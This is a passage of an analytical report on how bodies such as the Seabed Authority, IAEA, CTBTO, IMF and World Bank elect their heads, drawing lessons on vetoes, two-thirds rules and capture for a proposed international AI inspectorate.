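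The Council's chambers have little effect on who leads the Authority. The Council proposes candidates for Secretary-General, and the Assembly elects one of them. Because the Council can propose several candidates, its chambers don't have to agree on one. In 2024 the Assembly chose between two, electing Leticia Carvalho of Brazil over the incumbent, Michael Lodge, by 79 votes to 34.

The best-known proposal to choose a leader by double majority concerns the IMF. The British campaign group Bretton Woods Project and others have called for a managing director to need a majority of the weighted votes and a majority of member countries. With 191 members, 96 would have to agree, so the United States and the European countries could not impose a candidate whom most of the others opposed. The IMF has never chosen its head this way, but amending its founding treaty does take a double majority of three-fifths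 of the members and 85% of the votes. The United States can still block an amendment alone, because adding a count of countries doesn't remove a veto created by a high threshold for weighted votes.

### Which states should count as AI states?

An inspectorate that counted the votes of AI states separately would first have to decide which states qualify. If the group included only the United States and China, each would have a veto because one vote out of two is not a majority, as on the two-member council in the MIRI agreement.

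Either a larger group or the Seabed Authority's wording removes the veto. The table shows how many AI states are needed to block a candidate if all AI states vote.

| AI states in the group | To block, if a majority must support the candidate | To block, if a majority must not oppose the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |

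If a group can block a candidate only when a majority of its members oppose, neither member of a group of two can block alone. The United States and China could still block a candidate together, which would protect them from a director whom both considered reckless with industrial secrets.

Suppose instead that an inspectorate of 30 states had a group of seven "AI states" that make advanced chips, supply the machines for making them, or develop leading models: the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain and France. A candidate needs a majority in each group, which means four of the AI states and 12 of the other 23. Those 16 votes are the same number as a simple majority of all 30, but a state that wants to impose its own candidate has to win support in both groups. Four AI states or 12 of the others can block a candidate. If every state voted by coin toss, a candidate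 would have a 25% chance of being elected, the same as on the two-member council. But a single AI state could have stopped only 31% of the successful candidates by changing its vote, while a member of the two-member council could have stopped all of them.

Alliances make this less balanced than it looks. Five of the seven are American allies. The United States could block a candidate by persuading three of them, while China would have to win over three governments that depend on Washington for their defence. China could reasonably conclude that the larger group took away its veto and left the American one in place. Adding India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would help somewhat. China might also win the support of 12 of the other 23 states more easily than that of three in the AI group, and each power could then hope to block a candidate in one of the two groups.

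The AI group would also need a membership test that governments can reapply every few years. The Seabed Authority fills two of its chambers partly by shares of world trade and consumption and by investment, so a state can gain or lose its claim to a seat. An inspectorate could use installed computing power or chip production. A fixed list would be easier to negotiate, but it could last for decades. The five states that gained permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 1945 still hold them.

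Drafters could borrow another Seabed Authority rule, the one for approving mining plans. When the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, it goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote against it. If an inspectorate used a similar rule, an independent panel would name a director, who would take office unless both the AI states and the other members rejected the choice. An AI power could then no longer keep the post empty by refusing to agree. It would try to control the panel instead, so the danger of capture would move to the choice of panel members. No organisation is known to have chosen its head this way.

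### Could a director work without the great powers' consent?

Defenders of the veto can argue that a Secretary-General whom Washington or Beijing rejects would get nothing done, so it is better to discover the objection before the appointment. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group considers the UN's procedure irrational, but thinks the disorder may be worth it if the major powers then heed the person chosen, according to The Straits Times. Lie's last years in office support this view, since he kept the post without Soviet consent but was unable to do the job for long.

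Guterres's career, however, suggests that winning the major powers' approval does not secure their lasting goodwill. All five permanent members of the Security Council accepted him twice. In the final poll of 2016 he had 13 "encourage" votes and none against, and the Council recommended him again in 2021. The Straits Times reports that critics now see him as lacking influence because he fell out with both Washington and Moscow. An AI power would probably turn just as quickly on a director it had approved if that director found a breach in its data centres.

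The need for consent also affects who gets the job and how they behave in it. The Lowy Institute argues that the process favours a candidate "who frightens nobody", and says Rodrigues-Birkett drew many "discourage" votes after describing Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide. A commentary in Columbia Gorge News argues that the United States and Russia in particular want an administrator they can control. Ban Ki-moon, Secretary-General from 2007 to 2016, told the Council in December 2025 that the chance of a second term makes the Secretary-General too dependent on the permanent members, and proposed a single seven-year term.

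Grossi was still Director-General of the IAEA on 18 November, when he needed all five permanent members of the Security Council to let him become Secretary-General. All five have nuclear weapons, and several have strong views on how his agency handles Iran. Three of them discouraged him twelve days later. Nothing suggests that Grossi softened a finding, and no one outside the Council knows why the three objected. But the head of an AI inspectorate who hoped to become Secretary-General would have the same reason not to offend the United States or China, whatever rule the inspectorate used to appoint its head.

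A Secretary-General also depends on persuasion much more than an inspector does. If a treaty gives inspectors the right to enter a data centre, a government that refuses them is breaking the treaty, whether or not it voted for their director. It could still refuse, but the refusal would be visible and would have consequences. Great-power consent to the appointment is therefore less necessary for an inspectorate than for the UN, provided the AI powers consider the treaty worth keeping.

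Defenders of the veto are right that if China cannot block a candidate alone, the United States and enough other members can appoint a director whom China regards as hostile, and that China and enough other members can do the same to the United States. No double majority can fix this, because a treaty can't guarantee both that each AI power accepts the director and that neither power can keep the post empty.

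## How has the two-thirds rule worked at the nuclear verification bodies?

The IAEA's 35-member Board chooses the Director-General by a two-thirds majority. The United States, Russia and China each have one vote, and none of them has a veto. The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would use a similar rule to choose the head of an AI inspectorate, so the IAEA's elections are the closest test of that rule. In 2009 the Board needed twelve ballots over 98 days to choose Yukiya Amano, and one abstention decided the result.

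### Who votes, and how the Board counts

The two-thirds requirement for appointing the IAEA's Director General comes from the *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, which the Board wrote for itself, not from the IAEA Statute. Board members vote in secret, and only yes and no votes count. If all 35 members vote, a candidate needs 24 votes and 12 members can block. The quorum is 24 members, so 16 votes could be enough at a poorly attended meeting. The General Conference, the assembly of all IAEA member states, could approve the Board's choice by a simple majority of votes cast, but it has traditionally done so by consensus.

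A voting threshold is easier to challenge when it is set only in a board's own rules. The IAEA Board's rules can be changed or suspended only by two-thirds of the votes cast, but the IAEA Statute lets a simple majority decide which additional questions need two-thirds. In a long contest, a majority could argue that the Statute overrides the rules, and then lower the threshold to elect its own candidate. Amano's supporters did not try this in 2009, but an AI power backed by a bare majority might. Drafters could prevent this by putting the threshold in the treaty.

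The rule for filling Board seats affects elections of the head as much as the threshold does. Each year the outgoing Board fills 13 reserved seats. It designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and then the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. The other 22 members are elected under regional quotas, and most of them must leave after one term.

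Governments disputed this arrangement before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's membership, recounts that Egypt wanted countries claiming nuclear superiority to prove it. India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a colonial situation for the atomic age. Belgium, then a leading producer of nuclear raw material, argued that producers had a right to seats because there could be no agency without them. The Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, could make the same argument in negotiations on an AI inspectorate.

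In a Board debate recorded in the IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991), the Philippine delegate complained that the designated members were in fact permanent and that the Board could take no major decision without them. The numbers partly support this complaint. The thirteen reserved members, who include the United States, Russia and China, are one more than the twelve needed to block a Director-General, but all thirteen would have to attend and at least twelve would have to agree.

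In an AI inspectorate, the reserved members might agree more often. If 13 of the 35 seats were reserved, the United States could start every contest close to the twelve votes needed to block a candidate, since most of the leading AI states are its allies. China would have to look for twelve votes mainly among the elected members. With eleven or fewer reserved seats, the reserved members could not block a candidate by themselves at a full meeting.

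Someone would also have to judge which states are most advanced. At the IAEA, the outgoing Board does this by simple majority, because designation is not on the list of questions that need two-thirds. A bare majority could therefore choose members who would later help form a blocking third. IAEA members have not used the power this way. In June 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called Russia's conduct as a designated member unacceptable because of the war in Ukraine, but accepted that the designations followed the Statute.

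An AI board would come under more strain, because the ranking of countries changes faster in AI than in nuclear technology. An amendment to the IAEA Statute that made room for China was adopted in 1984 but took effect only in 1990. Another, adopted in 1999 to change how elected seats are distributed, had still not taken effect in 2026. Mayhew also reports that twelve member states belong to none of the regional groups and so cannot sit on the Board.

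### Twelve ballots in 2009

Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt was due to leave on 30 November 2009 after twelve years as Director-General. Two members of the Board stood to succeed him. The United States and most rich countries supported Amano, Japan's ambassador, while Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa drew support mainly from poorer countries, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Vote deadlock throws open race to head IAEA* (2009).

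The first dispute was over the date of the vote, which Amano's supporters wanted early and Minty's wanted to delay until June. The Board's chair, Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, chose 26 March, partly to leave time for new nominations if neither man could win. The US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/March Board* (2009), one of several leaked American cables on the contest, gives her reasons. The early date mattered a good deal because the Board deadlocked in March and still finished five months before the post fell vacant. A first vote in June would have put much more pressure on the side that needed a quick result.

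The ballots followed a fixed order. With two candidates left, members vote up to three times. If neither reaches two-thirds, a simple majority picks a "leading candidate", and members then vote yes, no or abstain on that person alone. If the leading candidate fails, members vote on the other in the same way. If both fail, the chair cancels the existing nominations and asks for new ones, and the same people may stand again.

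The UN Audiovisual Library's *IAEA / Elections* (2009) gives the results for 26 March. The US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG* (2009) gives those for 27 March, and the Mission's *IAEA/DG Race* (2009) gives those for July.

| Date | Ballot | Result | Amano's share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | First run-off | Amano 21, Minty 14 | 60.0% |
| 26 March | Second and third run-offs | Amano 20, Minty 15, both times | 57.1% |
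| 27 March | Choice of leading candidate | Amano 23, Minty 12 | 65.7% |
| 27 March | Yes or no to Amano | 22 yes, 12 no, 1 abstention | 64.7% |
| 27 March | Yes or no to Minty | 15 yes, 19 no, 1 abstention | – |
| 2 July | Three candidates | Amano 20, Minty 10, Luis Echávarri 5 | 57.1% |
| 2 July | Three run-offs | Amano 23, Minty 12, each time | 65.7% |
| 2 July | Choice of leading candidate | Amano 23, Minty 12 | 65.7% |
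| 2 July | Yes or no to Amano | 23 yes, 11 no, 1 abstention | 67.6% |

Japan lobbied 20 Board members between the two days of voting in March. Its prime minister, Taro Aso, telephoned President Lula to ask Brazil at least to abstain, but Brazil refused. Japan believed it had about 24 firm pledges on the morning of 27 March, though Amano had concluded before the decisive ballot that some governments were lying to him. He got 22 votes in that ballot, one fewer than he needed.

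Feroukhi reopened nominations, and five candidates came forward. According to the IAEA (2009), Amano received 20 votes in a straw poll on 9 June, Minty received 11, and Echávarri, a Spanish nuclear official, received four. The candidates from Slovenia and Belgium received none. No compromise candidate emerged, and by 2 July the Board was again choosing between Amano and Minty.

All three run-offs that day ended 23 to 12, which gave Amano 65.7% of the 35 votes when he needed 66.7%. In the afternoon's yes-or-no ballot he again received 23 votes, but one member who had been voting for Minty abstained. That left 34 votes, so Amano's share rose to 67.6% and he passed the threshold. If the IAEA had counted all Board members, including any who abstained, as the OPCW's Council does, Amano would have needed 24 votes. The Board would then have voted on Minty, who had no prospect of winning either.

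American diplomats thought that Russia and Spain had switched from Echávarri to Minty in the run-offs to stop Amano. The totals are consistent with this, since two of Echávarri's five votes went to Minty and three to Amano, but the ballot was secret, so the diplomats were guessing. If they were right, the Board chose a chief nuclear inspector whom one of the two largest nuclear powers had voted against. Nobody forced another ballot when the Board met the next day to make the appointment, though its rules allowed one, and Amano took office on 1 December. Russia had never publicly declared him unacceptable, and the secret ballot let it avoid admitting that it had lost. An AI power that had announced its opposition would find it harder to back down.

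### What one abstention is worth

A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast to win, which means at least twice as many yes votes as no votes. With *Y* yes votes and *N* no votes, *Y* − 2*N* must be zero or more. For Amano, *Y* − 2*N* was 22 − 24 = −2 in March, 23 − 24 = −1 in the July run-offs, and 23 − 22 = +1 in the final ballot.

An opponent who abstains instead adds two points to the score, an opponent who switches to yes adds three, and an abstainer who switches to yes adds only one. The abstention in March therefore made no difference. If that member had voted yes, Amano would have had 23 votes to 12 and still lost. He needed one of Minty's supporters to abstain or vote for him, and a single abstention would have been enough because 22 votes to 11 is exactly two-thirds.

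Persuading an opponent to abstain therefore gives a state trying to install a candidate two-thirds of the benefit of converting that opponent. Suppose an AI power has 18 reliable votes on a board of 35 and faces 17 opponents. It could win 24 to 11 by converting six of them, or 18 to 9 by getting eight to abstain. In a secret ballot, eight abstentions might well be easier to get than six conversions.

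Abstaining is much less useful than voting no to a state that wants to block a candidate. If a candidate leads by 24 votes to 11, one supporter can defeat the appointment by switching to no, but three would have to abstain to defeat it. Counting only votes cast makes deadlock less likely and capture somewhat easier, and it probably prevented a third round of nominations at the IAEA in 2009.

Tariq Rauf, a former official in the IAEA Director-General's office, argues in *The IAEA* (2019) that the separate vote on a leading candidate invites governments to offer inducements in private for the last few votes. He proposes that the Board instead either hold one final round without a break or start again at once. The risk of such deals was real in 2009, when a single member's abstention could decide the contest and that member could have demanded large concessions in return. But the yes-or-no ballot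 also allowed a tired opponent to let Amano win without choosing him over Minty. Three run-offs in July had produced no movement, which suggests that Rauf's reform would have prolonged the deadlock.

### One great power against an incumbent

Four years before Amano's election, the United States tried to deny ElBaradei a third term. US officials thought he was too soft on Iran, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq his inspectors had found no sign of the revived nuclear programme that the US alleged. An AI power might likewise try to block a director's reappointment after an unwelcome finding.

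ElBaradei needed the votes of two-thirds of the Board to be reappointed (IAEA, 2005). The United States opposed him but could block him only if eleven other members joined it. Too few did, so it dropped its opposition in June and the Board reappointed him. Under the OSCE's consensus rule, the United States could have blocked him alone.

The Bush administration had enough influence to remove the head of an international agency, and had secured a vote to dismiss José Bustani at the OPCW three years earlier. But many governments thought ElBaradei had been right about Iraq, and the United States would have had to ask them to punish him for it. Rauf, who worked for ElBaradei and is not a neutral source, regards the Nobel Peace Prize that ElBaradei and the agency shared that autumn as a vindication.

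Under a two-thirds rule, any twelve members of a 35-member body who have a grievance can still block an incumbent's second term. If an inspectorate of that size required only a simple majority for a second term, an AI power would need 18 votes to block the director. But the change would also make it easier for a director who served that power's interests to stay.

### Contests against the clock

In 1981, the Board also took a long time to replace Sigvard Eklund, a Swede who had led the agency for twenty years. It nominated Hans Blix, another Swede, by acclamation on 26 September, and the General Conference approved him the same day at its last session, according to the IAEA's *Hans Blix appointed Director General*. The approaching end of the conference probably helped the Board agree, because the members would otherwise have gone home without a Director-General for the term that began on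 1 December.

As a consolation to developing countries, the resolution that approved Blix, the IAEA's *Appointment of the Director General* (1981), noted that every head had come from a developed country and asked the Board to pay due regard to fair representation. The conference repeated the request when it reappointed Blix in 1985 and 1989, but the post did not go to someone from a developing country until he left in 1997. Members who end a deadlock by promising the other side the next turn should also set a date for it.

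In 2019 the Board had to replace Amano without warning after he died in office on 18 July. A senior official, Cornel Feruta of Romania, became acting Director-General, and inspections continued. On 2 August the Board set 5 September as the deadline for nominations and aimed to choose a successor in October.

Four candidates entered, and two straw polls reduced them to three: Feruta, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, and Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso. In the first formal ballot Grossi had 15 votes, Feruta 14 and Zerbo five. According to the IAEA (2019), Feruta moved ahead by 17 votes to 16 after Zerbo's elimination, but Grossi led the next ballot by 20 to 14. Feruta's 14 supporters were still two more than he needed to block Grossi indefinitely, as Minty's twelve had blocked Amano in March 2009. At least three of them must then have deserted him, because World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints its sixth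 director general* gives Grossi's final total as 24. That was two-thirds of the full Board, rounded up, so he would have won whatever the other members did.

Choosing Grossi took a little over three months from Amano's death. The need to fill an empty post helped, and so, probably, did the fact that the contest divided rich and poor countries less sharply than the one in 2009. In March 2009 South African diplomats had privately threatened countries that had not supported Minty with consequences in other nuclear negotiations. If the United States and China each had a candidate for an AI inspectorate, their supporters would have similar reasons to stay loyal, and the 2009 contest would be a better guide than the one Grossi won.

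Feruta was running the agency while competing to lead it, and an acting head in that position benefits from delay. The Board's rules require a two-thirds majority to appoint the Director-General but don't mention an acting one, so a simple majority could argue that it was entitled to install a stand-in. Under the same rules, an AI power with the 18 votes for a simple majority but not the 24 for two-thirds might prefer a friendly acting director to a permanent one who also had to be acceptable to its opponents.

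The Board reappointed Grossi without a contest in March 2023, for a term that runs until December 2027. For the 2009 election, the Board approved the procedure about thirteen months before the term ended. On the same schedule, preparations for choosing Grossi's successor would take place in late 2026. Grossi is also running for UN Secretary-General, and if he left at the end of December 2026, the Board would have to choose a successor quickly, as it did in 2019.

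### Members without a vote

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The treaty has not taken effect, so a preparatory commission of all the signatories governs the organisation. The commission chooses the Executive Secretary without a smaller board to shortlist candidates. If it cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

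Zerbo, who had lost the IAEA contest in 2019, had led the CTBTO since 2013 and sought a third term in 2020. The CTBTO had a term limit by 2009, when the European Union cited it to the IAEA Board as an example, but members disagreed over whether Zerbo could have a third term. Robert Floyd, an Australian nuclear official, stood against him and won the vote in May 2021. The term limit had not kept Zerbo out of the race, but it had let his opponents argue against him without criticising his work.

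The contest also raised the question of who could vote. CTBTO members that fall too far behind with their contributions lose their votes, and poorer countries are more likely to fall behind. This can change the result even when both sides lose the same number of votes. In a hypothetical vote of 180 members, 118 support a challenger and 62 support the incumbent, so the challenger falls two short of the 120 votes needed. If 30 members on each side had lost their votes, the challenger would need only 80 votes and would win with 88. The incumbent's side would have lost nearly half its votes, and the remaining 32 would be too few to block the challenger.

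A rich AI power could influence an election inexpensively by paying off the arrears of a dozen friendly governments shortly before the vote. A small country's contribution to an inspectorate might be a few thousand dollars a year, and the payments would look like generosity. A treaty could limit the effect by fixing the list of eligible voters when nominations open, or by letting members in arrears vote on the director even if they lose their other votes.

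### How close was Amano to Washington?

The best evidence on capture at a nuclear inspectorate is the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA* (2009), a cable dated 16 October 2009, three months after the Board chose Amano to head the agency. It reports that he told the US ambassador he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. He intended to keep the American who ran the agency's management, and wanted a "reliable person from a reliable country" in charge of nuclear safety and security. He had also asked Olli Heinonen, the head of inspections, whether the agency needed to change how it wrote its reports on Iran and Syria. Another cable, published as Scoop's *Cablegate*, says that Amano could replace all six deputies and had promised the Americans "no surprises".

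An AI power would hope to influence both appointments and the wording of reports. If the head of an AI inspectorate told the Chinese ambassador the same things about an investigation of an American company, the United States would call it capture, and most other members would probably agree.

Still, the cables are weaker evidence than the quotations suggest. They are paraphrases by diplomats who had campaigned for Amano and had good reason to report success. The conversations took place after his election, so they are not evidence that he had traded promises for American votes. He also told the Americans that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which rightly expected him to be fair and independent, and that he wanted to keep some "constructive ambiguity" about his plans. Other ambassadors may have been just as pleased after talking to him. The job required him to insist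 that Iran meet its obligations, and a Director-General with no ties to Washington could have done the same.

The cables contain no instruction to Amano and no evidence of an altered finding. The IAEA Statute forbids the Director-General to take instructions from any government and forbids members to try to influence how the Director-General does the job, but agreeing with a government in advance breaks neither rule. Amano's later record is also evidence that he did not simply serve the United States. From 2016 his inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits of its 2015 nuclear deal, and they kept reporting this for a year after Donald Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018.

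Directors general face accusations of bias however they are elected. Grossi won a slightly larger majority than Amano and faced no opponent in 2023, but Iran has accused him of partisanship too, as Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026) reports.

The two-thirds rule restrained the United States only modestly in 2009. Under a simple-majority rule, Amano would have won on the first ballot, by 21 votes to 14. The higher threshold forced his supporters to seek votes from developing countries, and Japan's incoming ambassador said afterwards that Amano could not have won without some of them. Amano planned to appoint at least one deputy from a developing country and to visit South Africa, Egypt and Malaysia early on, because he thought he would achieve little without their cooperation. These concessions were modest and did not extend to Iran. A two-thirds rule can block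 a candidate whom more than a third of the voters reject, but it can't stop one who privately reassures both sides.

The two-thirds rule may also encourage some of the deals that make capture possible. Rauf writes that IAEA elections may have become vulnerable to practices including vote-swapping between organisations, promises of senior posts, government loans and expenses-paid "technical visits". A state that needs 24 votes has to make more such offers than one that needs 18, and the last few members it needs know how much their votes are worth.

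Term limits would at least reduce what a government could demand later. In March 2009 the United States, the European Union and others proposed a term limit for the head of the IAEA. Russia opposed it, partly because some in Moscow saw it as a criticism of earlier directors, and the non-aligned states wanted to tie it to other reforms, such as a fairer distribution of senior posts. Australia said the proposal would not affect the contest then under way, since both candidates had said they would not seek a third term. The Board shelved the matter. In 2012 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which audits UN organisations, recommended a limit of two terms, and the Board did not adopt that either. Amano, one of the two candidates in 2009, broke his promise and began a third term in 2017, and the Board did not object.

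## Who chooses the head when votes are weighted?

When the IAEA's Board chose Amano in 2009, the United States had one of the 35 votes. At the IMF and the World Bank, it has about a sixth of all votes, far too few to appoint anyone alone, because both choose their heads by a simple majority. Yet every President of the World Bank has been American, and every Managing Director of the IMF has been European.

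### How the votes are divided

Most votes at the IMF are allocated by quota, the sum each member has to contribute. Under *Article XII*, a member gets one vote for each 100,000 special drawing rights in its quota (about $130,000 at the end of 2024). The remaining 5.502% of votes, called basic votes, are divided equally, which gives each member roughly 1,450. These make up nearly all of Tuvalu's votes, while the United States has 831,394 votes in total. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* use the same method, with one vote per share and 5.55% of all votes divided equally.

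The IMF (2025) and the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* list each country's votes. The European Union's figure in the table is the sum for its 27 members, which do not vote as a bloc.

| Member | IMF votes, April 2025 | World Bank votes, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 15.98% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 6.88% |
| China | 6.08% | 5.75% |
| European Union members | 25.5% | 22.6% |
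| Britain | 4.03% | 3.75% |

Each institution has a governing board of 25 executive directors, who represent the member countries. At the IMF, seven represent one country each, including the United States, Japan and China. The other 18 represent groups of countries, and each must cast the group's votes as a unit.

When countries share an executive director, a country's votes can go to a candidate it opposes. Spain and Mexico share an executive director at the IMF with several Latin American countries. In 2011 Spain supported Christine Lagarde, the French finance minister, for Managing Director, while Mexico had nominated its own central bank governor, Agustín Carstens. In a formal vote, their executive director would have had to vote against one country's preferred candidate or abstain.

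Groups of countries that share a seat can also give a bloc more votes than its members hold. In April 2025, officials from EU countries held seven of the IMF's 25 seats and controlled 29.7% of the votes, although six EU members belonged to groups whose executive director came from outside the EU. If an AI inspectorate used such groups, an AI power could gain a whole group's votes by winning over only the government whose official held the seat.

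### A simple majority and an old understanding

The IMF's Executive Board selects the Managing Director, who "shall cease to hold office when the Executive Board so decides". Both decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. The World Bank has the same rules for its President. Neither text requires grounds for dismissal or a hearing.

The United States therefore has no formal veto over either post. To block a candidate or a dismissal at the IMF, it would need allies with about 33.5% of the votes, roughly as many as it would need to push one through. Low attendance could reduce these numbers, because a meeting requires only a majority of executive directors holding at least half of the total voting power. If only half of the votes were present, slightly more than a quarter of the total would be enough to appoint or dismiss.

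The Congressional Research Service's *Selecting the World Bank President* describes an informal agreement under which the United States and western European governments have supported each other's candidates since the 1940s. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan together have 52.2% of the votes at the IMF and 49.2% at the World Bank, where Canada's votes take them past half. The United States can also reject a particular European candidate without ending the arrangement. In 2000 it refused to accept Caio Koch-Weser, the German whom EU governments had backed to head the IMF, and they put forward another German, Horst Köhler.

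The United States and China could make a similar bargain if there were two important AI posts to fill. Each would support the other's candidate, and the remaining members would have little say in either choice.

### Contests with a predictable winner

The IMF had to replace Dominique Strauss-Kahn in May 2011, after police in New York arrested him over an alleged sexual assault. Central Banking's *IMF could remove Strauss-Kahn from post if required* pointed to the clause allowing his dismissal, but he resigned within days. The executive directors from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa then jointly criticised the custom of choosing a European.

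Their governments did not unite behind an alternative. Carstens had support from much of Latin America and from Canada and Australia, but China, Russia and Brazil eventually backed Lagarde. The United States endorsed her on 28 June, the day the Board chose her by consensus. That year the IMF added a deputy's post, which by custom has gone to a Chinese citizen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). The timing suggests the post was a reward for China's support, although China had a good claim to a senior post anyway.

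The World Bank had its first real contest for president in 2012. Barack Obama nominated Jim Yong Kim, an American physician and university president. African governments nominated Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, then Nigeria's finance minister. José Antonio Ocampo, a former finance minister of Colombia, ran with Brazil's support. Three days before the decision, Ocampo withdrew and backed Okonjo-Iweala, complaining that governments were not judging candidates on merit. The board chose Kim on 16 April, but not unanimously. The United States, Japan, most of Europe and Russia supported him, while Brazil and South Africa had backed Okonjo-Iweala.

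By 2019, the only serious contest for the IMF post took place inside the EU, so states with roughly 70% of the IMF's votes had no part in it. EU finance ministers chose between Kristalina Georgieva of Bulgaria and Jeroen Dijsselbloem of the Netherlands. Georgieva won the support of about 56% of the governments, representing 57% of the EU's population. This fell short of the 65% of the population that the EU's usual rule requires, but Dijsselbloem conceded. No other country nominated anyone, and the IMF's Board appointed Georgieva in September.

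An IMF by-law barred anyone who had turned 65 from a first appointment as Managing Director. In 2011 it kept out Stanley Fischer, the head of Israel's central bank. Georgieva was 66 in 2019, when the IMF's assembly, its Board of Governors, removed the age limit shortly before nominations closed. A bloc with a simple majority of weighted votes can therefore change who is allowed to stand, unless the treaty sets the conditions.

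Ajay Banga, Joe Biden's nominee for World Bank president, was the only candidate when nominations closed on 29 March 2023, and the board confirmed him on 3 May. A government has little reason to nominate a respected minister if it can work out from the votes beforehand that its candidate will lose.

These contests were short. The IMF needed 41 days to replace Strauss-Kahn, compared with 98 days between the first and last ballots in the IAEA's 2009 election. A simple-majority rule makes blocking difficult, and the largest shareholders mostly wanted the same result. If the United States and China were on opposite sides in an inspectorate, the same rule would still produce a winner, but one of them would probably see that winner as captured by the other.

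An American also ran the IMF during both gaps. By custom, the First Deputy Managing Director is a US citizen and takes over when the top post is empty. An AI power that gave up the director's post in return for the deputy's could end up in charge during a deadlock.

### Two heads under investigation

In 2007 the United States could not keep its appointee, Paul Wolfowitz, in office as President of the World Bank. A panel of the Bank's board found that he had broken its rules by arranging a pay rise for his partner, who worked there. European governments wanted him to leave, while the Bush administration defended him until shortly before he resigned. The board never voted. His replacement, Robert Zoellick, was also American, so the United States kept the post.

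Georgieva's case is closer to what an AI inspectorate might face, because it concerned findings about a powerful member. In September 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the World Bank, found that as the Bank's chief executive in 2017 she had pressed staff to improve China's position in *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of business regulation. Staff changed the data, and China came 78th instead of 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Georgieva denied acting improperly.

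The IMF's Executive Board met eight times to decide whether Georgieva should stay. According to press reports, the United States and Japan pushed for a tougher response, while France and other European governments supported her. On 11 October the Board announced that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role and that it had full confidence in her. Janet Yellen, the US Treasury Secretary, told Georgieva that the report raised legitimate concerns but that there was no basis for a change of leadership without more direct evidence.

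The United States and Japan together had less than a quarter of the votes, so they would have needed the support of several large European shareholders to dismiss Georgieva. This protected her from removal by the United States alone, but it also meant that the governments that had chosen her largely decided whether she stayed. Outsiders can't tell how far the evidence persuaded those governments and how far they were protecting their own appointee.

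Weighting votes would not prevent this sort of influence. China had less than 5% of the World Bank's votes in 2017, and whatever influence it had over the ranking came from money the Bank wanted. An inspectorate that relied on an AI power for chips, experts or funds would be open to the same kind of influence.

### Weights that lag behind the economy

China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. China still has only about 6% of the votes at the IMF and the World Bank. The United States is also underrepresented, because it chose to let its voting share fall to reduce its financial commitments, though never so far as to lose its veto over major changes.

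That veto slows any correction to the vote shares. In December 2010 IMF members agreed on reforms that would give large emerging economies more votes. Key parts amended the founding treaty, so the United States could hold them up. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (March 2014) told Congress that the reforms still lacked the US approval they needed. Congress gave it in December 2015. By January 2016, 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017).

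The latest attempts at reform have changed nothing so far. The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) reports that the World Bank's 2025 shareholding review ended without a realignment. IMF members agreed in 2023 to raise all quotas by half, but the increase still needs approval from the US Congress and would leave relative shares unchanged. In September 2026, finance officials from the BRICS group of emerging economies again asked for a stronger voice at both institutions, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026).

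In April 2026 the IMF's members endorsed principles that call for an "open, inclusive, merit-based, and transparent procedure" for choosing its head (IMF, 2026). ThisDay's *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (2026) describes this as a step that could weaken Europe's hold on the post. That seems optimistic, because the IMF described its 2011 selection in much the same words and the principles do not change the voting rule. They also call on members to avoid "excessive change" in any country's quota share in a single review.

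Partly because it was dissatisfied with its voting share, China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which the United States has never joined. China has 26.4% of the bank's votes. Electing or removing the president requires the support of two-thirds of the members, holding at least three-quarters of the votes, so China can veto either decision. Both presidents so far have been Chinese.

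### What would an AI inspectorate count?

The founders of an AI inspectorate could weight votes by computing capacity, by contributions to its budget or by population. Weighting by computing capacity would suit the United States best. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in a database of large AI systems, and China about 15%. The database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, so the true shares could be quite different. This section uses contributions to the UN's regular budget for 2025–2027 as a proxy for contributions to an inspectorate's budget.

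| Basis for votes | United States | China | How quickly shares change | Who could gain by inflating the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, early 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | Within a year or two | States that host data centres |
| UN budget contributions, 2025–2027 | 22% | 20% | At each three-year revision | Rich states, if voluntary payments count |
| Population, 2025 | About 4% | About 17% | Over decades | Populous states, but only slightly |

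With 75% of the votes, the United States could appoint and dismiss the director alone, even under a two-thirds rule, so China would have little reason to join. The 52% that Forethought proposes for its AGI project would give the United States less control.

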